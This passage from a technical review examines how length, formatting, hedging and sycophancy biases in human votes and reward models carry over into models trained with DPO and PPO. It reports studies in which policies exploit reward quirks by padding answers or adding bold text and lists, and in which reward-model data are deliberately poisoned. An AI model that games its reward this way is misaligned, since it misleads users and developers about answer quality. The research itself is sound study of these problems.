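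The effects of length and style vary with the task, however. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, style affected votes differently when models answered with web search, so in August 2025 the company made the ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking the default there. In May 2026 it began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-model chats. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same organisation as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term for each of these biases to the regression it uses to control for style.

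The most detailed recent estimates come from France. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues analysed about 127,000 Compar:IA votes using one regression that included formatting, length and several measures of language. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11.0% higher odds of winning, so it would win 52.6% of the time against an otherwise equal rival. One standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 8.3%. Lists had no clear effect after controlling for the other variables.

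Compar:IA's coefficients aren't comparable with the Arena's, although they seem to show that French voters care more about bold text than length, the reverse of what the Arena found. Compar:IA's regression uses the raw difference between answers instead of the relative one, and some of its language measures overlap with length and absorb part of length's effect. In both datasets, the apparent importance of one trait depends heavily on which others are in the regression.

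Controlling for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th in the Compar:IA ranking. The full set of controls moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places.

### How much of a vote these traits predict

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that, before any controls, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Gemini models wrote the longest answers on the site. When Scale controlled for length, formatting and loading time together, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th, and GPT-5 Chat took first place. OpenAI's o3 often returned plain text because of how its API formats answers, and it rose from 9th to 5th when Scale controlled for formatting alone.

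Most battles, though, have a much smaller length gap than 2,000 tokens. Liu (2026) tested how well style predicts ordinary Arena votes, using 98,000 battles from 2025 and eleven simple features such as word count, bold text and hedging. The measure was AUC, the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss. Style alone gave an AUC of 0.656, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The AUC fell to 0.585 for battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other.

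I think Liu overstates the result in concluding that the top of the leaderboard has become a beauty pageant, since 0.585 is not much better than guessing. The coefficient for word count fell from 0.58 in mismatched battles to 0.14 in close ones, which suggests that much of the apparent advantage of long answers came from stronger models writing more. A regression with a score for every model, like the Arena's, already accounts for this.

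For *The State of HUMAINE*, Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, asked 23,707 members of the public in Britain and the United States to talk to two unnamed models and choose a winner. It then tried to predict about 50,000 clear choices from everything it could measure in the conversations, including length, structure, hedging, flattery and quality scores from a language model. Its accuracy peaked at about 66%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Using an LLM judge that was given both conversations and the person's earlier reasoning raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

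The remaining third could be taste, inattention or some quality of the answers that nobody has found a way to measure. Prolific says that to tell these apart it would need to have the same people repeat the same comparisons, which it hasn't done yet.

On Compar:IA, a regression on the models' identities and formatting matched 63.5% of the votes it was fitted to. Adding length and language raised this to 64.2%. Style therefore helps little in predicting any one vote. It can still determine a ranking, because it shifts thousands of votes in the same direction while other influences largely average out.

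Prolific disagrees with the other sites about length. After controlling for model strength, it finds that an answer one standard deviation more verbose has 4% lower odds of winning, and it calls length an "exonerated suspect". But it also says that language models assigned its surface scores, and a model's verbosity rating may reflect needless words rather than total words. A long, thorough answer would then count as long on the Arena but hardly verbose on HUMAINE. Both results could be right if voters like detail and dislike padding.

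The measured effect of flattery shrinks when the analysis allows for model strength. Across all of Prolific's votes, one standard deviation more flattery multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.33. Adding the models' strengths to the regression lowered that figure to 1.12. About 60% of the apparent effect therefore came from differences between models rather than from people's reactions to flattering answers. A reward model trained on the pooled votes, without information about which model wrote each answer, could learn the larger effect.

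### What a regression on votes leaves open

All these estimates come from answers that models happened to write, so the confounding problem from the previous section still applies to them. LMSYS acknowledged this when it introduced style control.

Controlling for length can erase a real difference in quality. Suppose voters care only about the number of correct facts, each of which takes 50 tokens to state. One model gives six facts on average and another gives four, with some variation from prompt to prompt. The answer with more facts is always longer and usually wins, so a regression will show a strong effect of length even though no voter cares about it. Adjusting for length also adjusts for the number of facts, so the better model loses its lead.

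On Scale AI's SEAL Showdown, answers that took longer to load tended to win. Scale suggests that users may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But models that reason before answering are slower, and the reasoning may also make their answers better. Controlling for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th. If users were responding to better answers, the adjustment penalised the model for the time it spent producing them. Scale acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

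The AlpacaEval results have the same ambiguity. Even after length control, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers scored 41.9% against its ordinary ones. The length control may have been too weak, or the concise answers may have left out something useful.

The opposite problem is leaving a trait out of the controls, so that its effect stays in the model's score and looks like quality. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation more variety in vocabulary (the share of different words in any stretch of 50) raised the odds of winning by 16.8%, more than either bold text or length. The Arena's style control, as published in 2024 and 2025, has no term for vocabulary variety or for unjustified confidence, and the latter may matter more. Prolific found that answers whose confidence better matched the evidence lost slightly more often (odds ratio 0.91).

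Zilinskas and colleagues compared the raw and adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted rankings measure capability better. They recommend publishing both side by side, so that readers can see how much a model's place depends on the adjustment. That seems right to me, since the two rankings answer different questions.

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate an individual answer's quality from the effect of a fixed trait such as its length. If a long answer scores 1 point higher than a short one on the Bradley-Terry scale, it could be better by 1 with no length bias, equally good with a bias of 1, or worse by 1 with a bias of 2. All three predict the same votes. The same holds for any number of answers, because adding some amount to the quality of every long answer and subtracting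 it from the bias leaves every prediction unchanged.

Collecting more comparisons doesn't reveal how much of a judge's preference comes from quality and how much from length. Xu and colleagues tested this on 48 sets of comparisons by real LLM judges, and even 26 times as many comparisons gave no information about the split. Any method that reports a corrected score for each answer therefore has to get the split from an assumption, usually that quality and length are unrelated. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this assumption improved results on a benchmark whose bad answers are designed to look good, but worsened them on two others, where longer answers tended to be better.

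The strict form of this proof doesn't apply to the Arena's regression, because the regression scores models and a model's answers vary in length. But that variation isn't random either. A model's answer to a particular prompt may be longer because it contains more information.

Xu and colleagues added counterfactual pairs to their comparisons, showing the judge the same content at two lengths. With these pairs, the data could distinguish bias from quality for the first time. However, someone still has to write the longer version without making it better.

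## How reward models inherit and magnify the bias

A reward model trains on the same kind of comparisons, usually without counterfactual pairs. It can therefore rely on length or formatting more than the voters did.

### Small imbalances in the training pairs

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report in *From Lists to Emojis* that, across about 50,000 Arena votes, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing ones 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of the winners and 4.5% of the losers, and lists appeared in 38.8% of the winners and 31.7% of the losers. The gap in bold text was wider when GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, where it appeared in 42.8% of the winners and 16.8% of the losers. Longer answers also won 56% to 63% of the time across open preference datasets, according to a count by Singhal and colleagues cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026).

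The open reward model FsfairX, built on Llama 3 8B, shows how such imbalances carry over. It trained on a cleaned-up mixture of public datasets, about 700,000 pairs in all. Zhang and colleagues took answers that had a certain trait, made copies without it, and compared the scores on 200 such pairs for each trait:

| Trait | Share of chosen training answers | Share of rejected training answers | How often FsfairX preferred the version with the trait |
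|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| Lists | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Links | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
| Affirmative phrases such as "Sure" | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation marks | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emojis | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

In all six rows, FsfairX favours traits that were more common in chosen answers and disfavours those that were more common in rejected ones. Its preferences are far more lopsided than the data. Exclamation marks were only half a percentage point less common in chosen answers than in rejected ones, yet FsfairX preferred the version without them more than 70% of the time.

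But these win rates make the magnification look bigger than it is. The answer with the higher score wins the comparison, however small the difference. Suppose 55% of people prefer the bold version of every answer. A reward model that learned this perfectly would score the bold version 0.2 higher, so the bold version would win 100% of the comparisons. To show that a reward model has exaggerated a preference, we need the size of the score gap, or cases where the reward model gives the higher score to the version people like less.

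### Many rewards fit the same votes

In the earlier example, voters care only about correct facts, and each fact takes 50 tokens to state. A reward of 0.5 per fact and a reward of 0.01 per token give every answer made up of such facts the same score. The two rewards therefore have the same training loss, as does any average of them.

The two rewards rank answers differently only when the answers break the pattern. For example, if one answer gives four facts in 200 tokens and another pads two facts out to 300 tokens, the reward for facts favors the first by 2 to 1, while the reward for tokens favors the second by 3 to 2. The developer could not have determined from the votes which of these rewards the model had learned.

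Real preference data isn't this perfectly confounded, but it still leaves a lot of room. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public set of about 80,000 pairs. They tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. They then trained a second reward model on the same pairs, but gave some pairs more weight than others:

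| Test pairs | Ordinary training | Same pairs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer has the richer style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Incorrect answer has the richer style | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The ordinary reward model chose the correct answer less than half the time when the incorrect answer was longer or better formatted. The reweighted model relied on style much less, but its overall accuracy was almost the same, so comparing the two on overall accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

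A reward that relies on the wrong trait can seem to work until the trait stops correlating with quality. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* by using DPO to train a small Llama model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Details such as lobby size and number of employees didn't matter, but they correlated almost perfectly with quality in the training data.

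The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on new pairs like those in training. Its accuracy fell to 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and to 64% when the correlation was reversed. A model that used only the irrelevant details would have been wrong nearly every time in the reversed test, so the model had mostly learned the right attributes, along with some of the wrong ones. However, the irrelevant details had a 0.99 correlation with quality in training, which is much stronger than the correlation between length and quality in real votes.

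### How much weight training gives to length

Moya and colleagues also derive how much weight training will give an irrelevant trait. Their theory covers DPO with a simple policy that scores answers by a weighted sum of their traits. Training then amounts to logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected answers, as it would for a simple linear reward model.

If the differences in score are small, training settles on weights $\theta$ (measured from the starting model) that satisfy

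$$\Sigma\,\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\mu$ lists the average difference between chosen and rejected answers in each trait, and $\Sigma$ contains the averages of the products of those differences. Suppose there are just two traits, content $c$ and length $s$, scaled so that the average squared difference in each is 1. If $\rho$ is the average product of the two differences, the weight on length is

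$$\theta_s=\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mu_s-\rho\,\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

A reward model can give weight to length because chosen answers are longer on average than rejected ones ($\mu_s$), which Moya and colleagues call mean spurious bias. It can also do so because length and content vary together ($\rho$), which they call correlation leakage.

Collecting more votes of the same kind doesn't help, because it makes the estimates of $\mu$ and $\rho$ more precise without changing the resulting weight. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* reports the same result for a small neural network, which the formula doesn't strictly cover. On test pairs where the irrelevant traits favored the wrong option, the network's accuracy stayed at around 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

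For example, if $\mu_c$ is 0.4 and $\rho$ is 0.5, the better content of the chosen answers accounts for a length gap of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the actual gap is 0.3, length gets a positive weight, 40% as large as the weight on content. Length gets zero weight if the gap is 0.2 and a negative weight if it is 0.1.

The weight is zero if votes follow the Bradley-Terry model and depend only on content. Moya and colleagues' theorem allows for this exception, since they prove only that the weight is "generically" nonzero. But in their post they go further, telling a commenter that training will put weight on how good an answer looks even if the preference data perfectly match how good it is. That doesn't follow for Bradley-Terry votes if the reward model can read an answer's content without error, even when length correlates with quality.

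So the bias must have another cause. The obvious candidate is that voters overrate length, but Moya and colleagues assume in their theory that changing only the irrelevant traits would never change a vote. A commenter on the post objects that real raters often label answers by how good they look at a glance, which would make looking good the best predictor of the label.

The other candidate is that length is much easier to read than content. A language model can easily detect a bulleted list or a long answer, but to tell whether a proof is right it may have to work through the proof. Suppose the voters judge content perfectly and ignore length, while the reward model's reading of content contains a random error with variance $v$, on the same scale as before. The ratio of the two weights is then

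$$\frac{\theta_s}{\theta_c}=\frac{\rho\,v}{1-\rho^2}$$

With $\rho$ = 0.5 and no error, length gets no weight. If the error is as large as the real differences in content ($v$ = 1), length gets two-thirds as much weight as content. If $v$ = 2, length gets a third more weight than content. Voters with no length bias can therefore produce a reward model with a strong one, simply because the model is worse than they are at judging content.

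An older reward model seems to have favoured longer solutions when it could not tell which were correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave reward models correct and incorrect solutions to grade-school maths problems, averaging 171 and 184 words. A 2023 reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, did no better than chance at choosing the correct ones. When the team had a language model pad the correct solutions to an average of 477 words, the DeBERTa model began choosing them at a high rate.

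### Comparing reward models with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of reward models with people. They tested length, lists, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user or flattering them) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). Their raters liked lists but disliked padding.

They used 100 questions for each trait. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from the Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The questions for vagueness were mostly about research on language processing, where a vague answer is clearly worse.

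The team also tested four reward models on the counterfactual pairs that the raters had judged. These models had 2 to 27 billion parameters, and all had been trained on the Skywork pairs. The team tested three LLM judges as well: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

They report skew, which is how often a model prefers the version with more of the trait, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. Both are needed because a model and a group of people could each prefer the jargon-filled version half the time and still disagree on every pair.

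Across all five traits, the reward models went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Fine-tuning on counterfactual pairs reduced this to 32.5%. The models agreed with people most on structure, where they preferred the list version 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and their miscalibration was only 12.6%.

The reward models preferred the padded version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. For both jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. On sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of the pairs. The LLM judges chose the agreeable version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

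Always picking the higher score can't explain the length result, because people and reward models leaned in opposite directions. The correlations also had opposite signs. The difference in length between two answers correlated at −0.09 with people's choices and 0.67 with a reward model's. Averaged over the five traits, the correlations were −0.12 and 0.36.

Part of the gap may come from differences between the raters and the people and models that labelled the training data. Most of the raters had to justify their choices in writing, so they probably read more carefully. With about 100 pairs per trait, the human percentages could also easily be off by several points.

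To see where the preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. The reward models' figure was 89.5%, but the gap doesn't show that they exaggerated the preference, because answers in ordinary pairs also differ in content, which often outweighs the formatting. When the content was the same, people also chose the list nearly every time.

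Jargon is different. When only one answer in a training pair used jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, perhaps because technical terms often come with expert content. When jargon was the only difference between two answers, raters chose the one with jargon 20.9% of the time. Reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, which is much closer to the training figure. A reward model that has only seen jargon alongside other differences has little chance to learn that people dislike it.

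Length is the most puzzling trait, because the Skywork data don't seem to favour longer responses. In the 2,500 pairs, length correlated with the label about as weakly as it did among the raters. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that chosen examples in the full dataset averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, counting the prompt. Moya and colleagues' formula would predict a penalty for length here. Yet when Li and colleagues trained a reward model on this dataset, its RM-Bench scores correlated with length at 0.53.

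One possible explanation is that the reward model started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had already been through preference training and may have passed on a bias toward length. Another is that the average doesn't represent the typical pair, since a few very long rejected answers can raise it a lot.

The 0.53 may also overstate the bias, because it was calculated across answers to different prompts. If scores are higher on prompts that need long answers, length and reward will correlate even if the model doesn't favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged only about 0.10 in absolute value across five reward models. Differences between prompts can't explain Bharadwaj and colleagues' result, though, because the two answers in each of their pairs responded to the same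 prompt.

### Adding bias on purpose

Natural data mix too many traits to show how little bias is enough to affect a reward model. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a known amount. They started with about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 had labelled, and filtered out the answers that contained bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which the chosen and rejected answers were identical except that the chosen one had the formatting. Finally, they trained a reward model from Llama 3 8B on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs for each trait:

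| Added pairs | Approximate number | Preference for bold after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 100 | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 250 | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 500 | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 1,000 | – | 79.5% |

Adding 100 pairs that favored lists to the training data raised the reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 71.5%. When 0.7% of the training pairs favored bold text and 1.4% favored lists, the reward model preferred bold text 83% of the time and lists 80% of the time.

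This is less surprising given that the two answers in each added pair differ only in formatting, so the reward model can predict the label only by giving formatting a higher reward. All the added pairs push in that direction, and the filtering removed the ordinary pairs that could have pushed back. The experiment shows that a small, consistent signal is enough to bias the reward model when nothing opposes it. Real, unfiltered votes include many pairs in which the answer with the list lost, so the experiment doesn't show how much bias the same number of added pairs would add to them.

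Li and colleagues used the same recipe in December 2025, with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs. They report that a standard reward model then preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5% of the time. Both figures, and the four benchmark scores beside them, are identical to results that Zhang and colleagues had already published for a reward model without any correction. Li and colleagues seem to have reused them as a baseline, so this probably isn't a replication. Zhang and colleagues had left naturally formatted answers in the training data for that experiment, which may be why the preferences are stronger than the 83% and 80% above.

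Zhang and colleagues next tested whether optimisation would exploit the bias. They began with best-of-N, using the reward model with both biases to pick from up to 256 answers by Llama 3 8B Instruct. The share of selected answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Even the reward model with no added pairs raised both shares, though by less.

Training had a much larger effect. This time the team began with a version of Llama 3 8B that had not been through preference training and almost never used bold text. They compared one round of DPO on 60,000 prompts with three rounds of 20,000, in which the updated model wrote new answers for each round. They also trained a model with PPO:

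| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list | Length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one round | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Three rounds of DPO produced over six times as much bold text as one round with the same number of prompts, probably because a reward model can only favour bold answers if the policy writes some. In a single round, all the answers come from a model that uses bold about once in 270 answers. When there are several rounds, each one after the first starts from a model that uses bold more often, so the reward model has more bold answers to select.

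The AlpacaEval scores improved at the same time, so a developer watching them would have seen steady progress. Some of that progress may have come from formatting, because AlpacaEval corrects only for length, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text 89.5% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

The repeated-training experiment has no run with an unbiased reward model, so it is hard to say how much the added pairs contributed. Two models that other teams trained from the same starting point, using reward models that had not been deliberately contaminated, give a rough comparison. The one trained with iterative DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of Zhang and colleagues' models, while the one trained with PPO used it in only 7.9%. Ordinary preference data can evidently produce at least as much bold text as deliberately contaminated data, but the amount varies a lot between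 reward models and training methods.

### Which biases remain in newer reward models

Among reward models' biases, length bias has shrunk the most. Fein and colleagues compared the 2023 DeBERTa model with four newer reward models, one from the Allen Institute for AI and three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers selected 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million. On RewardBench 2, a general test for reward models, the correlation between response length and reward was 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 for the Skywork model based on Llama 3.1 8B.

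On the maths problems, several of the newer models had the opposite bias. They picked the correct solution less often after padding had nearly tripled its length, and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer instead. Penalising padding seems reasonable, but not when the penalty outweighs correctness.

Formatting bias has also shrunk in the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which Wang and colleagues describe as the state of the art in resisting both length and formatting bias on RM-Bench. But it persists in other models. The Gemma reward model that scored below chance against richly styled wrong answers dates from September 2026, although it was trained on the older and much smaller Skywork dataset.

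All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested still penalised uncertainty. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. They also preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same answer with a hedge, although users need the opposite. Prolific's voters had a mild bias in the same direction, so the reward models may have inherited theirs from people.

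Sycophancy persists too. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model got right without help, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often the reward model went along with the suggestion:

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
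| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The ideal figures would be 0% and 100%. The larger Skywork models come closest, but they still switch from a right answer to the user's wrong one about a quarter to a third of the time. The Allen Institute's model does so more than half the time. It is the same size and has the same base model as one of the Skywork models, so the difference probably comes from the preference data or the training method.

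Fein and colleagues also found two biases that nobody had described in reward models before. One is position bias, where the reward models favour some places in a question's list of options over others, with deviations of 2% to 28%.

The other bias is a preference for the writing style of particular language models. For each of ten language models, the team measured how much more probability it assigned to an answer than the other nine did, then correlated this difference with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the language models. The newer reward models were no better than DeBERTa in this respect. A policy from a favoured model family could therefore earn a somewhat higher reward just for writing in that family's style.

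## How the bias passes from the reward to the trained model

Even a slight bias toward length in a reward model can train a language model to write much longer answers. Voters who prefer longer answers still often choose the shorter one, but maximising a reward learned from their votes gives the language model no incentive to do the same.

### Why maximising turns a tendency into a rule

Suppose longer answers win 57% of votes, and a reward model has learned only this. It scores the longer answer higher in every pair, by about 0.28 on average, so best-of-N sampling always picks the longest answer. Similarly, if a weighted coin lands heads 57% of the time, the best strategy is to bet on heads at every toss.

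The extra length depends on N and on how much the answers' lengths vary. If lengths are normally distributed with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50, the longest of 2 answers averages 228 tokens, the longest of 16 averages 288, and the longest of 64 averages 317. These figures would be the same whether longer answers won 51% or 90% of votes.

Picking the answer with the highest reward favors long answers less when the reward also depends on things other than length. Suppose the reward rises by 0.01 per token but also varies, with a standard deviation of 1, for reasons unrelated to length. The best of 16 answers then averages about 240 tokens, compared with 288 if the reward depended only on length. The better a reward model is at telling good content from bad, the less often length decides which answer wins.

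### The shift under a KL penalty

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the size of the reward matters as well as the order. Keep the same starting model, with mean length $\mu=200$ and standard deviation $\sigma=50$. Let the reward rise by $a=0.01$ per token, which means that voters prefer an answer 50 tokens longer 62% of the time, and set $\beta=0.5$. By the earlier formula for the ideal policy, the probability of length $\ell$ becomes

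$$p^*(\ell)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{a\ell}{\beta}\right)\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\ell-\mu-a\sigma^2/\beta)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The last step completes the square. The result is another normal distribution with the same spread and a new mean:

$$\mu+\frac{a\sigma^2}{\beta}=200+\frac{0.01\times 2500}{0.5}=250$$

The mean stops at 250 because ten more tokens would add 0.10 to the reward but 0.11 to the penalty.

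Halving β doubles the shift, and doubling the spread of the starting model's lengths quadruples it. For these lengths, the 57% tendency from the earlier example corresponds to a reward of about 0.005 per token. With β = 0.1, that reward moves the mean from 200 to 325 tokens. Fewer than one in 150 of the starting model's answers are that long, so people who voted on those answers would rarely have seen one.

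Real answer lengths usually have a longer right tail than a normal distribution, which makes the shift larger. If the tail is heavy enough and the reward keeps rising with length, only the developer's cap on answer length would stop answers from getting longer.

Traits that go together in the starting model's answers also move together. Take the number of list items as a second trait, with a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.6 with length. Their covariance is $\kappa=0.6\times50\times3=90$. If the reward pays $a$ per token and $b$ per list item, a general result that Lamparth and colleagues give for normally distributed traits becomes

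$$\Delta_{\text{length}}=\frac{\sigma_\ell^2\,a+\kappa\,b}{\beta},\qquad \Delta_{\text{lists}}=\frac{\kappa\,a+\sigma_s^2\,b}{\beta}$$

where $\sigma_\ell$ and $\sigma_s$ are the two standard deviations. With $a=0.01$, $b=0$ and β = 0.5, the average answer gains 1.8 list items, although the reward ignores lists. If the reward also pays 0.1 per list item, the answer gains 3.6 items and 68 tokens instead of 50. Half of the added list items then come from the reward for length.

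If a model already tends to use lists when it writes at length, training it to write more will also make it use more lists. Voters don't cause this correlation between length and lists.

### How much of the gain was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment on length in preference training. They used PPO to train instruction-tuned models based on Llama 7B on three sets of preferences. WebGPT contains human judgments of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and prompts steered one of them to be unhelpful.

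To separate the effect of length from everything else, the team sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bucket before and after training. A gain within a bucket must come almost entirely from something other than length. Dividing the average gain within buckets by the total gain gives the share of the improvement that length doesn't explain.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
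|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Same share with a stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |
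| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% figure for WebGPT is fragile because training made the answers so much longer that few buckets contained answers from both before and after. Singhal and colleagues repeated the run with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, so length still explained most of the gain. Stack's share is higher partly because its answers started near the maximum length and had little room to grow.

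The length-only runs replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest reward at a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT, and lower rewards to shorter or longer outputs. The resulting models did about as well as those trained on the learned reward. The differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance, since each comparison used only 500 prompts.

However, the judges responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained on the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens but won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference, because it discourages repetitive filler, which is improbable under the starting model, and so pushes the policy toward more natural ways to write at length, such as adding description.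 When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens but won only 53% of the time.

Two of their examples show that the effect was mixed. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the starting model gave a one-sentence answer that credited muscle memory. After PPO, the model also listed discomfort, safety, personal choice and medical conditions, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice. When asked which mixture a magnet can separate, the starting model picked paper and plastic cups, while the trained model correctly picked iron and aluminium nails and explained why. A vote for the longer answer would be reasonable on the magnet question but doubtful on the bed question.

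### Attempts to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried seven changes to the method. Four were changes to PPO: a stronger KL penalty, rescaling the rewards, subtracting a penalty for length, and leaving long answers out of the updates. The other three changed the reward model's training data by balancing it so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, adding pairs in which the losing answer belonged to a different prompt, or keeping only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

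Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO:

| Change | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary PPO) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | Training failed | Training failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers left out | 127, 48% | Training failed | Training failed |
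| Balanced data | No result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched answers added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No change worked on all three datasets. The clear success was balancing the Stack data by length, which produced answers shorter than the starting model's and a higher win rate than ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, so without length the model had learned almost nothing. On RLCD, the reward still correlated with length at 0.62 after balancing.

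The other attempts partly worked. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128 and lowered the win rate by one point, a loss many users would gladly accept. But answers from every PPO variant were still longer than the starting model's, and their reward was lower than with ordinary PPO.

The team traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which scored the two answers in most training pairs about equally. When a model strongly favored the wrong answer, it was usually the longer one. This fits the earlier explanation that a reward model relies on length when it can't distinguish answers by content. The scores of a reward model trained on harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and PPO with that reward did not lengthen answers, so reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make answers longer.

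These experiments used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. A 13-billion-parameter reward model was only slightly more accurate, but that is a narrow test of scale. The win rates also come from simulated judges, which are prompted OpenAI models that may favour longer responses. The measurements of reward and length are stronger evidence because they don't depend on those judges.

### Summaries with less room to grow

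Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had checked for the same problem three years earlier, using human judges. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the influence of length, they used only posts whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, but the trained models still learned to write longer summaries.

Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred the models' summaries to the human-written ones by about 5 percentage points. People still preferred the summaries from the largest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that model's advantage over one of the same size trained only on example summaries.

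A third is much less than the 85% to 98% that Singhal and colleagues attributed to length on WebGPT, but the first figure is a share of human preference and the second a share of reward. The short target length also left OpenAI's models little room to expand. Stiennon and colleagues trained and monitored their labelers closely, until the labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The reward may therefore have contained more information about quality.

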